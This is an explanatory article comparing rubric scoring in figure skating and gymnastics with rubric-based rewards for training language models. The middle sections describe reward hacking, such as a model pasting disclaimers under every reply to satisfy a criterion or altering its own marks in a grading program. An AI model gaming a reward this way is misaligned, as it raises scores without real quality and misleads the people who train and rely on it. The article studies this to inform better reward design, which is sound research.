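# Scoring Rubrics in Judged Sports and What They Suggest About Rubric-Based Rewards for AI

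## How is a performance turned into a score in sport and in AI training?

In judged sports, such as figure skating, artistic gymnastics, diving and snowboarding, officials decide who wins, rather than a clock or a count of goals. For most of the twentieth century, skating and gymnastics judges gave marks up to a fixed maximum, 6.0 in skating and 10 in gymnastics. In the mid-2000s both sports switched to a rubric, a written list of criteria, each worth stated points, from which officials build up a total. Skaters and gymnasts could then look up what each jump or somersault would earn and plan around it.

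Since about 2025, developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have used a similar method for questions that have no single right answer a computer can check. They write a list of weighted criteria, have another model mark each answer against the list, and train on the total, which is called a rubric-based reward. This method shares a problem that skating and gymnastics officials have faced for two decades, which is that competitors get better at collecting the listed points without always performing better.

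### Why skating dropped the 6.0 and gymnastics the perfect 10

Under skating's 6.0 system, each judge gave two marks, one for technical merit and one for presentation, and the marks served only to rank the skaters. Each judge's ranking then counted as a vote. At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, five of the nine judges put the Russian pair Elena Berezhnaya and Anton Sikharulidze ahead of the Canadians Jamie Salé and David Pelletier. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, then said the head of her federation had pressed her to favour the Russians, an account she later withdrew. The International Olympic Committee gave the Canadians a second set of gold medals, and the International Skating Union (ISU), the sport's governing body, suspended both French officials.

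When a panel splits five to four, one corrupt vote can change the winner, and outsiders can't check that vote if all they have is a ranking. The ISU introduced a new system in 2004, partly because of the scandal, according to the Wikipedia entry *ISU Judging System*. The entry lists three advantages over the 6.0 system: more detailed feedback for skaters and coaches, better consistency among judges, and a precise measure of the gap between one skater and the next.

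Gymnastics had its own judging controversies at the 2004 Athens Olympics. In the men's all-around final, officials set the maximum score for the South Korean Yang Tae-young's parallel bars routine at 9.9 when it should have been 10. He finished third, 0.049 points behind the winner, Paul Hamm of the United States, a gap smaller than the missing 0.1. In the high bar final, the crowd jeered the Russian Alexei Nemov's mark until the judges raised it. In 2006, the International Gymnastics Federation, now World Gymnastics, replaced the perfect 10 with a score that has no upper limit. Many leading routines had already reached the old maximum for content, so an extra somersault added nothing to the score, and the federation wanted to reward harder routines. It also wanted difficulty and execution scored separately so that people could see which had decided a result.

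The Athens error, though, occurred because officials misidentified what Yang had done. An open-ended code still depends on someone identifying the athlete's moves correctly, as does skating's code.

### Skating: base values, execution and components

The ISU divides scoring between two groups of officials. A technical panel of three people from different countries uses slow-motion replay to identify each element, including the type of jump, the number of rotations and the level of a spin. This determines the element's base value, the points it is worth before anyone considers quality. A separate panel of up to nine judges then gives the element a grade of execution (GOE), a whole number from −5 to +5. The judges also mark the whole programme on a scale up to 10 for each of three program components, which are composition, presentation and skating skills. According to the ISU, a group of experts,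 including experienced skaters and coaches, sets the base values, and judges mark "without comparing each skater in relation to all others", whereas under the earlier 6.0 system their job was to compare skaters.

The score for one segment of a competition, such as the free skate, is:

**Segment score = (base values + GOE) + program components − deductions**

Figure skating uses a trimmed mean to combine nine judges' marks into one. Rule 353 in the ISU's *Special Regulations & Technical Rules* (2018) requires deleting the highest and lowest marks, averaging the rest, and rounding to two decimal places. A panel of fewer than five judges keeps all its marks. Each step of the grade of execution (GOE) then changes an element's value by 10 per cent in singles and pairs, and by 16 per cent in ice dance, according to the ISU's *Figure Skating Judging System*.

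Alysa Liu of the United States did a triple loop in the women's free skate at the Milan Olympics on 19 February 2026. The official marks, in the ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026), make it an easy case to follow:

- The technical panel identified a triple loop, base value 4.90.
- The nine judges gave 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3 and 3.
- Without the 4 and the 2, seven 3s remain, so the trimmed mean is 3.
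- One step is 10 per cent of 4.90, or 0.49, and three steps make 1.47.
- The jump earned 4.90 + 1.47 = 6.37.

Amber Glenn's triple loop the same evening went worse, and its score shows more of the scoring rules. She did it late in her programme, where certain jumps earn a 10 per cent bonus on base value, so it started at 5.39 points. Her marks were −4, −4, −3, −3, −4, −5, −2, −2 and 0. With the −5 and the 0 dropped, the other seven average −3.14. Each step is still worth 0.49, because the bonus does not apply to the GOE, so she lost 1.54 and kept 3.85. The trim removed the mark of the one judge who had seen nothing to mark down, but averaging all nine marks would have given her only 0.07 more.

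Over the whole free skate, Liu's base values came to 62.94 and her GOE to 14.80, for an element score of 77.74. Her components averaged 8.96, 9.32 and 8.86. The ISU multiplies each component by a factor, here 2.67, to keep the two halves of the score roughly in balance, and that gave her 72.46 for components. With no deductions, her total was 150.20, the best of the night. About 42 per cent of it came from the base values of her elements, 10 per cent from how well the judges thought she did each one, and 48 per cent from their view of the performance as a whole.

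Adeliia Petrosian's score includes a deduction, the last term of the formula. She fell on a quadruple toe loop, which has a base value of 9.50. The technical panel found the jump short of rotation, which cut its base value to 7.60. All nine judges gave it −5, which halved that to 3.80, and the fall took 1.00 off her total. Her segment score was 76.93 + 65.71 − 1.00 = 141.64. The failed jump still added a net 2.80 points, a little less than the 3.30 base value of a double Axel.

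The values change from year to year. The ISU issued the current table for singles and pairs, Communication 2786, in June 2026. In *ISU 2026-27 Scale of Values in Figure Skating*, Slater found small changes to base values and new choreographic elements within an unchanged framework. The triple loop still had a base value of 4.90 at a junior event that September, according to another set of the ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026).

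### Gymnastics: one sum that goes up and one that comes down

A gymnast's score also has a part for content and a part for quality, but the two never touch until the end:

**Final score = D-score + E-score − penalties**

The D-score, for difficulty, starts at zero and has no fixed maximum. The E-score, for execution, starts at 10 and loses points for faults. World Gymnastics calls adding points "positive judging" and deducting them "negative judging" in *8.3 Scoring* (2025), its rule for aerobic gymnastics, a related discipline with a third mark for artistry.

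Vault has the simplest D-score because each vault is one element with one listed value. In the 2025–2028 Code of Points for *Women’s Artistic Gymnastics*, a forward handspring over the table is worth 1.60. Adding half a turn on the way down raises the value to 2.00, a full turn to 2.60, one and a half turns to 3.20, two turns to 3.60, and two and a half turns to 4.00.

On the other apparatus, the D-score is the sum of several parts. In an invented balance beam routine, the eight hardest elements, which are the only ones that count, are worth 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, or 3.0 together. The gymnast earns another 2.0 for meeting all the composition requirements, such as including a turn and a dance series, and a bonus of 0.3 for linking some elements without a pause. Her D-score is 5.3. The execution judges take off 1.0 for a fall and an average of 0.9 for bent knees, wobbles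 and a step on landing, which leaves an E-score of 8.1. She also loses 0.1 for running over time. Her final score is 5.3 + 8.1 − 0.1 = 13.3.

Skating and gymnastics score execution differently, which affects what competitors attempt. A gymnast loses one point for a fall whether the skill was easy or hard. In skating, each step in the grade of execution (GOE) is worth more on elements with a higher base value, so the same +3 from the judges adds 2.85 points to a quadruple toe loop and 0.99 to a double Axel. The sports also changed in slightly different ways, as skaters responded to the list of base values and gymnasts to the lack of a maximum score.

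### How a rubric becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model (the policy) produces outputs, each output receives a number (the reward), and training shifts the model towards outputs that earned higher rewards. Mathematics and programming suit this method well because a computer can compare the final answer with a key, or run the code against tests, and give a 1 or a 0. The closest equivalent in sport is a race, where a clock determines the result.

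No answer key exists for a good reply to a worried patient. Developers can train a separate reward model on people's preferences between pairs of answers, but such models need many comparisons and tend to pick up on surface features like length and formatting. Developers can also ask a strong model for an overall grade, which is roughly how skating was judged before 2004. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the rubric as a middle course that captures more than right or wrong and is easier to inspect than a general impression. Rubrics are also useful where an answer key exists. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), points out that checking the final answer gives no information about the reasoning behind it, and describes rubrics that penalise false steps in mathematical work that an answer key would miss.

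OpenAI released HealthBench, a well-known set of such rubrics, in 2025 as a test rather than a training method. It contains 5,000 medical conversations. Doctors wrote about 48,000 criteria for judging the replies, nearly ten per conversation. The criteria cover qualities such as factual accuracy, safety and clear communication.

To use a rubric in training, developers give the policy a prompt and let it write an answer. A verifier, usually another language model, reads the answer and decides whether each criterion holds. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had their verifier give a short explanation and a true or false for every item, with the instruction that a criterion with several parts counts only if the answer meets all of them. A formula then turns the verdicts into one number:

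$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. Criteria with positive weights describe things an answer should contain, while those with negative weights describe faults, and the answer earns points for avoiding them. Dividing by the sum of the weights' absolute values keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria does not count for more than a prompt with seven.

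Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever at home, and the rubric has four items: giving a correct dose of a suitable medicine (+5), listing the warning signs that call for a doctor (+3), using plain language (+2), and recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children (−4). Ignoring their signs, the weights add up to 14. An answer that gives the right dose, uses plain language and does not recommend aspirin, but leaves out the warning signs, earns 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 points, for a reward of 11/14, or about 0.79.

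Other answers to the same question show how much the score depends on the weights. An answer that meets all three positive criteria but also recommends aspirin gets 10/14, only a little less. A blank page gets 4/14 because it doesn't recommend aspirin.

For the last step, updating the model being trained, both Gunjal and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to one prompt and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers earn 11/14, 9/14, 6/14 and 4/14, the average is 7.5/14. The algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the first two more likely and answers like the last two less likely. The model never reads the rubric during this training, whereas a skater can read the table of values.

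The verifier can make mistakes, and the policy trains on them. To measure how often this happens, Mahmoud and colleagues also score the answers with a reference panel of three stronger models from different companies. The panel's verdicts never enter the reward.

### What *Rubrics as Rewards* reported

Gunjal and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, tested whether scoring with a rubric beats asking a judge for an overall grade. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For each question, a stronger model used a reference answer to write a rubric with seven or eight criteria on average. The model in training wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, judged them.

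The question in one of their medical examples is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. Using the right formula and recommending a dose of about 150 milliequivalents each carry a weight of 5. Explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit is worth 4. Showing the calculation and using the patient's data are worth 3 each, interpreting the lab value is worth 2, and leaving out the danger of overcorrection carries a penalty of 1. Under the formula of Mahmoud and colleagues, an answer that met every other item but got the dose wrong, the one thing the question asked for, would score 18/23, or 78 per cent. Gunjal and colleagues actually trained with coarser weights, set by category, which would give the same answer a slightly higher score of 81 per cent.

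Gunjal and colleagues' main result, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, was that training on rubrics worked better than training on a judge's overall grade from 1 to 10. They report relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Rubrics written for each question also did better than a generic list of criteria used for every prompt.

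In the variant that did best, however, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave the answer a single grade instead of adding up a score for each item. The criteria guided the judge's impression but didn't replace it. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights more transparent but "brittle". The single-grade method is closer to how skating judges mark a program component, where they consider a list of criteria and settle on one number, than to how element scores are added up.

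In a further comparison they trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 conversations they had held back:

| Source of the reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Overall grade, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall grade, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

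A rubric written by a model that had not seen a good answer worked barely better than giving the judge a good answer for comparison, so much of the benefit seems to come from expert knowledge, in whatever form. Penalties, which both sports rely on, made no measurable difference in a separate test, where the score was 37.2 per cent with or without them. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the model that wrote the rubrics was bad at predicting what would go wrong.

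The 31 per cent gain on HealthBench calls for some caution, because HealthBench also scores answers with a rubric and so rewards the same kind of answer as the training did, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence that the policy learned something more generally useful, because multiple-choice answers are scored against a key.

### Gaming, cheating and improvement

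In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A skating total and a rubric-based reward are both proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the designer wants, and each becomes a target as soon as someone trains for it.

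Gaming means raising the score without a matching rise in the quality the score was meant to measure. In AI, this is usually called reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues use a slightly stricter definition, in which the reward goes up while the policy moves away from good answers. The definition used here also includes cases where the score rises and quality stays the same. For example, a model games a safety criterion if it learns to paste the same disclaimer under every reply, and a skater games the table of values if she bends a spin into an awkward position only because it raises the level.

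Cheating breaks the rules or corrupts the people who apply them. A judge who trades her vote is cheating, and a model that changed its own marks in the grading program would be doing the equivalent. The disclaimer and the awkward spin, however, break no rule, so an honest official has to award the points. Legitimate improvement can look the same as these tactics on the score sheet. If Glenn practises her loop until it earns +3, her total goes up because her skating is better, which is what the ISU intended when it gave the jump a value.

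So the score alone cannot distinguish gaming from improvement; that takes a separate judgment of quality from someone who is not adding up the same points. Mahmoud and colleagues also distinguish two sources of error. The verifier may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, much as a technical panel may pass a jump that was short of rotation. A better verifier helps with these errors, but not with those that arise when the verifier applies the rubric correctly and the rubric omits something that matters.

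The two systems can be matched part by part, though the matches are inferred from how the systems work and don't come from the rule books or papers. The match is loosest for the verifier, whose yes-or-no output is more like the technical panel's decision about which jump it saw than a judge's grade from −5 to +5.

| Part | Judged sport | Rubric-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Who performs | Competitor | Policy |
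| What earns points | Code of points or scale of values | Rubric |
| Worth of one item | Base value or difficulty value | Weight of a criterion |
| Who marks it | Judges and technical panel | Verifier |
| How the next attempt changes | Practice and a new programme | Update towards high-scoring answers |

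## What did figure skaters do once every element had a published value?

Skaters and their coaches built programmes around base value, the part of the score they could calculate in advance. In *Taste or Strategy?*, Liu and Shen (2026) collected the marks for 23,254 performances from ten seasons of major competitions. On average, base value made up over 90 per cent of the element score. Execution adds little for an ordinary skater because judges' grades cluster just above zero, averaging 0.47 on the −5 to +5 scale over the last four seasons. Execution matters more for top skaters. In Milan, for example, base value made up 81 per cent of Alysa Liu's element score.

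Component scores, the other half of the total, are capped. In the 2018 women's free skate the maximum was 80 points, and the Olympic silver medallist, Evgenia Medvedeva, scored 77.47. Perfect marks from every judge would have added 2.53 points to her score, while turning one triple Lutz into a quadruple would have added 7.60 in base value alone.

### The second-half bonus

Until 2018 the ISU added 10 per cent to the base value of every jump in the second half of a programme, to reward skaters for jumping on tired legs. At the Pyeongchang Olympics, the Russian skater Alina Zagitova opened her free skate with a choreographic sequence, a spin and a step sequence, and put all seven of her jump elements after the halfway point. The bonus raised their total base value from 46.10 to 50.71, a gain of 4.61 points. Evgenia Medvedeva put five of her seven jump elements in the second half and gained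 2.83 points. Both women scored 156.65 for the free skate, and Zagitova won gold because she had led by 1.31 points after the short programme.

Some of that bonus rewarded a harder feat, since Zagitova landed seven jump elements in a row while tired, but the complaint was about the shape of the programme. A public radio report from WUWM (2018) noted the scrutiny of her layout and also credited her with using the first half to show artistry and dramatic flair. Judges could mark a lopsided programme down under composition, one of the five components at the time. They gave her 9.29 there to Medvedeva's 9.71, a gap worth 0.67 points after the multiplying factor. Zagitova's advantage from the bonus was 1.78 points, so the layout would have gained her points even if it had caused the whole composition gap.

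Other leading skaters also put many of their jumps in the bonus period, though she was an extreme case. By Hersh's count in *Balancing act*, nine of the top ten men in that season's Olympic free skate put five of their eight jump elements there. At the Russian championships, three of the top ten women put all seven there.

From the 2018-19 season, the ISU limited the bonus to the last jump element of the short program and the last three of the free skate. Applied to the Pyeongchang free skates, this rule would have lowered Zagitova's score by 3.31 points and Medvedeva's by 1.04. The difference between those reductions is larger than Zagitova's winning margin. Applying the rule to the short program would have changed the gap little, because both skaters had also put all their jumps in the second half. But neither would have skated the same layout under a different rule. Coaches began rearranging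 programs as soon as the ISU announced the limit. Tom Zakrajsek, an American coach who supported it, told Hersh that many choreographers had expected the bonus to cover two jumps in the short program and four in the free skate, and that parents now had to pay for trips to get programs adjusted.

Skaters soon filled the three places that still earned a bonus with their most valuable combinations. At the Grand Prix Final in December 2025, the last three jumping passes by the American Ilia Malinin were combinations that each included a quad, according to the ISU's score sheet. They earned him a bonus of 4.87 points, more than Zagitova had earned from seven elements. The 2018 rule brought jumps back into the first half of the programme, where Malinin did four of his, but it still rewarded skaters for saving their best jumps until late.

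### Levels for spins and steps

The base value of a spin or step sequence depends on its level, from basic up to 4, which the technical panel sets by counting specified features. The ISU's *Communication No. 2089* (2017) lists the values for the Pyeongchang season. A combination spin with a change of foot is worth 1.7 points at the basic level and 3.5 at level 4, while a step sequence rises from 1.5 to 3.9.

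The conditions for a level 4 step sequence left choreographers little choice of turns. The ISU recognised six types of difficult turn or step: twizzles, brackets, loops, counters, rockers and choctaws. Each type could count at most twice, for a maximum of twelve, and level 4 required eleven. Every level 4 sequence therefore had to contain all six types, at least five of them twice, whatever the music. The skater also had to perform five of the types in both directions and meet three further conditions, such as using the arms, torso or hips enough to affect balance for a third of the pattern.

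Spins had a longer list of thirteen features, including difficult positions, a jump within the spin, and eight revolutions without a change. Most features counted only once per programme, which stopped skaters from repeating a favourite but left them all working through the same list. The top ten women in the 2018 Olympic free skate performed thirty spins between them, and the ISU's score sheet lists all thirty as level 4, so the level no longer separated the best skaters. Seven of the ten used one of the same two sets of three spins. Some of this uniformity comes from rules about which kinds of spin a free skate must include, and the score sheet doesn't record the positions skaters held, so it can't show how alike the spins looked. A skater who held a simple, beautiful position could lose points for leaving the features out.

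The ISU had anticipated that skaters might use ugly movements to earn a feature. If a skater let her free leg drop for a long time while preparing a difficult camel position, the technical panel still awarded the feature, but the judges were to lower the grade of execution for "poor/awkward/unaesthetic position(s)". The lower grade did not always cancel the gain from the feature. Moving a combination spin from level 3 to level 4 added 0.5 points. Losing one grade subtracted the same 0.5 if the grade was positive, so a good spinner gained nothing from an awkward feature. Below zero, losing a grade subtracted only 0.3, so a poor spinner still gained 0.2.

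The choreographic sequence avoids the problem by having no levels. In 2017-18 it had a fixed base value of 2.0, and a skater could raise the score above that only through execution, as Medvedeva did when she earned 3.80. The ISU has since extended this approach to a spin but has kept levels for step sequences. Under *Communication No. 2788* (2026), those levels still depend on the variety of difficult turns.

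### Quadruple jumps

The men's Olympic champions show how quickly quads, jumps with at least four rotations, spread through the sport.

| Olympics | Men's champion | Quads attempted in his free skate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Evan Lysacek (United States) | 0 |
| 2014 | Yuzuru Hanyu (Japan) | 2 |
| 2018 | Yuzuru Hanyu (Japan) | 4 |
| 2022 | Nathan Chen (United States) | 5 |
| 2026 | Mikhail Shaidorov (Kazakhstan) | 5 |

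The champion did not always attempt the most quadruple jumps. A year before the 2018 Pyeongchang Games, Chen was already doing five in one programme to Hanyu's four, according to Rocker Skating's *Men's free (FINAL)*. At the Games, Chen attempted six, which by Hersh's count supplied 63 per cent of his base value (72.41 of 115.11 points).

Scientific American's *How the ‘Quad God’ lands impossible jumps* traces the quad race to a scoring system that caps artistry marks but not technical scores. This gave skaters a reason to learn quads, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same system was in force in 2010, when Lysacek won without one. The article also describes changes in training that made it possible for more skaters to learn quads. Coaches now use pole harnesses to hold skaters up while they learn a jump, and software that replays and overlays videos of their attempts. Better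 conditioning and injury prevention also helped.

In 2018 the ISU tried to slow the race for quads. It cut their base values, shortened the men's free skate by 30 seconds and reduced its jump elements from eight to seven. Skaters could now repeat only one type of quad in a free skate, down from two. The ISU also widened the grade of execution from ±3 to ±5 and tied each grade to the element's base value.

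| Jump | Base value, 2017-18 | Base value in 2025-26 | Change | Highest possible score before the bonus, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quad Lutz | 13.6 | 11.5 | −15% | 16.60 → 17.25 |
| Quad flip | 12.3 | 11.0 | −11% | 15.30 → 16.50 |
| Quad loop | 12.0 | 10.5 | −13% | 15.00 → 15.75 |
| Quad Salchow | 10.5 | 9.7 | −8% | 13.50 → 14.55 |
| Quad toe loop | 10.3 | 9.5 | −8% | 13.30 → 14.25 |
| Triple Lutz | 6.0 | 5.9 | −2% | 8.10 → 8.85 |

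The last column helps explain why the cuts did not end the race. A skater who did a quad superbly could now earn more for it, because the wider range of grades added more than the cut took away. Someone who did one badly lost more than before. Even after the cut, the base value of a quad Lutz was nearly twice that of a triple Lutz.

The limit on repeats meant that skaters who wanted more quads had to master more types. The American Vincent Zhou could do four types, which was enough for six quads in one programme under the old rule but only five when one repeat is allowed. Zhou welcomed the limit, telling Hersh that six or more quads "pretty much completely destroys the program". Malinin went on to master all six types, including the quad Axel, which has four and a half rotations and which nobody else has landed in competition. His free skate in December 2025 had a quad in each of its seven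 jump elements, the most the repeat rule allows. He did all six types and repeated the Lutz.

Few skaters can come close to this. The top ten men in the free skate at the Milan Olympics attempted an average of 3.5 quads each, according to the ISU's score sheet. Malinin led after the short program, but in the free skate he managed only singles or doubles on his planned quad Axel, loop and Salchow, and he finished 15th in that segment. Six weeks later he won the world championships with five quads, doing triples in place of the quad Axel and the quad loop.

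### Teenage quads and the changes of 2022

Women's skating went through the same race in less time. At a Grand Prix event in Moscow in November 2019, the 15-year-old Russian Alexandra Trusova attempted four quads, fell on one and again on a triple loop, and still won the free skate by more than 11 points. Rocker Skating's *Ladies free (FINAL)* (2019) lists her component score as 66.92, against 74.07 for Medvedeva, who finished second. The judges clearly preferred Medvedeva's skating as a whole, but Trusova's element score was 20.57 points higher.

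At the Grand Prix Final three weeks later, Trusova and fellow Russian Anna Shcherbakova had element scores of 96.80 and 94.52, according to the ISU's *Ladies* (2019). Zagitova, the Olympic champion, had 57.84 and came last of six, although her component scores were almost level with Shcherbakova's. She had skated poorly, so a fairer comparison is with the American Bradie Tennell, who had no deductions and earned 71.65. Alena Kostornaia, another Russian, relied on triple Axels instead of quads. She came within 0.51 points of winning the free skate and won the event overall. Later that month Zagitova announced a break from competition, at 17.

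Quads are easier for narrow, prepubescent bodies, which rotate faster, so the points for quads favoured very young skaters. In 2018 the Netherlands asked the ISU to raise the minimum age for senior competition from 15 to 17, but the proposal did not get the four-fifths vote it needed to reach the agenda. In 2022 the 15-year-old Kamila Valieva became the first woman to land a quad at the Olympics and was involved in a doping case. That June the ISU voted to raise the minimum age to 16 for 2023-24 and 17 from 2024-25, citing skaters' health.

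Scientific American reports that quads have since faded from women's skating. Liu won in Milan at age 20 without one, and with an element score well below the Russians' in 2019. It is hard to say how much of this the age limit caused, because the ISU also barred Russian skaters in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, and most of the women who did quads were Russian. Petrosian, who tried one in Milan, competed as a neutral athlete.

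In 2022 the ISU also reduced the five program components to three, partly because judges' marks for the five tended to rise and fall together. Presentation now covers much of what performance and interpretation of the music did, and transitions, the movements that link one element to the next, no longer get a separate mark. The ISU raised the factors that multiply the component marks, so skaters can still earn up to about 80 points from components in the women's free skate and 100 in the men's.

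The other change concerned jump sequences, in which a skater steps straight from the landing of one jump into an Axel. The ISU had awarded only 80 per cent of the jumps' combined base value for these, and from 2022-23 it awarded the full amount. None of the top ten women in the 2018 Olympic free skate included a jump sequence, while all of the top ten men in the Milan free skate did. This compares a women's event with a men's event, but it is hard to see why every leading man would include a sequence if the value had stayed at 80 per cent.

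### The case for the new system

Defenders of the scoring system regard the quads as progress. Ted Barton, a Canadian official who helped create the system, compared them to times in the 100 metres and heights in the high jump when he spoke to Hersh. He has a point, because a quad Lutz is harder than a triple and the higher score correctly reflects that. Learning a quad is different from moving the same jumps later in the programme or adding an awkward position to reach level 4. The objection to quads is mainly about how much weight difficulty should have relative to everything else people value in skating.

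Judges can still put a less difficult programme ahead. The Georgetown Voice (2022), a student newspaper, pointed out that Shcherbakova's component scores helped her win gold at the Beijing Olympics over Trusova, whose free skate had five quads. Kaori Sakamoto of Japan took bronze without a quad or a triple Axel. In the men's event, the American Jason Brown earned positive grades on every element of his free skate, but he did no quads and finished sixth. Karen Preston, one of his former coaches, told Scientific American that she would hate to lose what he has brought to the sport.

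Skaters can also use published score sheets to see what to fix. In 2018 the technical panel ruled that Sakamoto took off from the wrong edge of her blade for a triple Lutz, which cut the jump's base value, including the bonus, from 6.60 to 4.62. Under the 6.0 system, she would have seen a slightly lower technical mark from each judge and had to guess why.

People also disagreed about artistry in the 6.0 era. At the 1994 Olympics, Oksana Baiul of Ukraine beat the American Nancy Kerrigan by five judges to four, and one of the five had the two women tied until the higher artistic mark broke the tie in Baiul's favour. People argued about that result for years. The old presentation mark measured artistry no more reliably than today's scores do, and it came with even less explanation.

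### The 2026-27 rules and the objections to them

Under the ISU's latest revision, which took effect this season, free skates have six jump elements instead of seven, and a choreographic spin replaces one of the spins with levels. Slater (2026), in *ISU Congress 2026*, says the new spin needs at least three revolutions, on one or two blades, with any number of changes of foot. The ISU (2026) said it was meant to give skaters more creative freedom and encourage artistic expression. The Euler, a small linking jump, no longer counts as a jump.

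The new table of values, Communication 2786, raises the price of things other than jumps. An ISU score sheet from a junior men's event in September 2026 shows how:

- A level 4 combination spin with a change of foot is worth 4.20, up from 3.50.
- The choreographic sequence is worth 3.50, up from 3.00, and the choreographic spin is also worth 3.50.
- The Euler, which used to add 0.50 to a combination, adds nothing.

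The quad Lutz, quad Salchow and triple Lutz on this score sheet have the same values as in Milan. Lev Lazarev, who won that free skate, put quads in five of his six jump elements. One junior's programme is weak evidence, but his choice makes sense, because a skater who has to drop a jump will drop a low-value one.

The effect on a leading senior would probably be modest. Jumps made up 84 per cent of the base value in Shaidorov's winning free skate in Milan. Under the new values, they would still make up about 81 per cent if he dropped his lowest-valued jump element, replaced a spin with the choreographic spin and kept the rest of the programme the same. Golden Skate's *ISU Tightens GOE rules and Refines Judging Criteria for 2026–27 Season* reports that the ISU has also tightened the limits on execution marks, so the balance will depend partly on how strictly judges apply them.

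Most skaters and coaches were at least cautiously positive about these changes, according to Anything GOE's April 2026 report *Athletes and Coaches Want a Say on Big Changes from the ISU*. The ISU's congress had agreed to them in 2024 but delayed them until after the Olympics. Malinin did not want to lose a jump. Others worried that judges would not use the right criteria for the choreographic elements, which have no features to count.

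The ISU's longer-term plans drew stronger objections, especially a proposal to cut the free skate from four minutes to three and a half. The choreographer Lori Nichol said skaters would have to rush about "like chickens with their heads cut off" to fit in their tricks. The head of the ice dance technical committee told coaches that he agreed with them and that the ISU's council had not asked the committee to take part in the decision. Malinin and Yuma Kagiyama, the gold and silver medallists at the world championships, asked for skaters to have more say. By then the proposal's status was unclear; according to one report, the ISU had postponed the changes until 2030.

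Stéphane Lambiel, a former world champion who now coaches, said that removing a jump makes room for choreography but shortening the programme takes that room away again. A four-minute programme with seven jump elements has one every 34 seconds. Removing one element raises the interval to 40 seconds, but also shortening the programme to three and a half minutes brings it back down to 35. The ISU made a similar pair of cuts in 2018, when the men went from eight jump elements in four and a half minutes to seven in four, and gained about half a second per jump.

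## What happened in gymnastics when difficulty lost its upper limit?

Within five years of the 2006 decision to remove the limit on difficulty, gymnasts were performing harder routines and receiving lower execution marks. It is hard to say how much the harder routines caused the lower marks, because the sport's federation also raised the deductions for mistakes, and judges may have become stricter in applying them.

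### How a D-score grows

*MAG CoP 2025-2028*, from the international gymnastics federation (FIG), sets the current men's rules. On every apparatus except vault, each skill has a letter value, from A (0.1 points) to J (1.0). Officials count the dismount and the seven best other skills, with at most four from any one group of related movements. Repeating a skill earns no extra points.

The gymnast also gets credit for covering each required group, usually 0.5 for a skill of D or above and 0.3 for an easier one. The credit for the dismount equals its difficulty value, so in effect that value counts twice. Some difficult skills earn connection points when a gymnast links them directly, and a landing without a step adds 0.1 on most apparatus.

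A hypothetical high bar routine has one E, three Ds, three Cs and a D dismount, which the gymnast lands perfectly. He then replaces the dismount with an F, but bends slightly in the air and takes a small step on landing, losing 0.1 for each.

| | D dismount, done well | F dismount, done less well |
|---|---|---|
| Eight counted skills | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Group credits | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Bonus for the landing | 0.1 | 0 |
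| **D-score** | **4.8** | **5.1** |
| **E-score** | **8.4** | **8.2** |
| **Total** | **13.2** | **13.3** |

His score went up even though his dismount got worse. Before 2006, a gymnast whose routine already had the maximum start value of 10 would have gained nothing from the harder dismount and lost the 0.2. Upgrading a skill in the middle of a routine can add even more. If one of the Cs is the only skill he has from its group, replacing it with a D adds 0.1 for the skill and 0.2 in group credit, so he could make two extra small errors and still gain 0.1. The 1.0 deduction for a fall would more than cancel either gain, although Vanessa Ferrari won the 2006 world all-around title despite falling.

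FIG tells gymnasts in the same code that they "must never attempt to increase the difficulty" at the expense of execution. But it tells execution judges to ignore difficulty and deduct the same amount for the same error on any skill. They can take off 0.2 for the bend and the step, but nothing more because the gymnast gave up execution for difficulty. FIG does want the points to influence what gymnasts perform. One stated purpose of its *2022–2024 Code of Points* for women is to guide coaches and gymnasts in composing routines.

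### The men's European Championships, 2005 to 2011

*Trends in E and D Scores and Their Influence on Final Results*, by Leskošek, Čuk and Bučar Pajek of the University of Ljubljana, is the most detailed record of what followed the 2006 change. It covers all six apparatus at the men's European Championships from 2005, the last year of the old rules, to 2011, except for 2007, whose scores the researchers could not obtain. The data include more than 3,300 qualification performances, plus the finals. To compare 2005 with later years, the researchers subtracted 4 from each 2005 routine's start value and treated the result as a D-score.

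These are the median scores in qualification:

| Apparatus | D-score, 2006 | D-score, 2011 | E-score, 2005 | E-score, 2006 | E-score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 5.40 | 5.50 | 9.26 | 8.70 | 8.34 |
| Pommel horse | 5.10 | 5.20 | 9.14 | 8.21 | 7.53 |
| Rings | 5.20 | 5.40 | 9.25 | 8.43 | 8.00 |
| Vault | 6.60 | 6.20 | 9.51 | 9.40 | 9.15 |
| Parallel bars | 5.10 | 5.55 | 9.28 | 8.85 | 8.51 |
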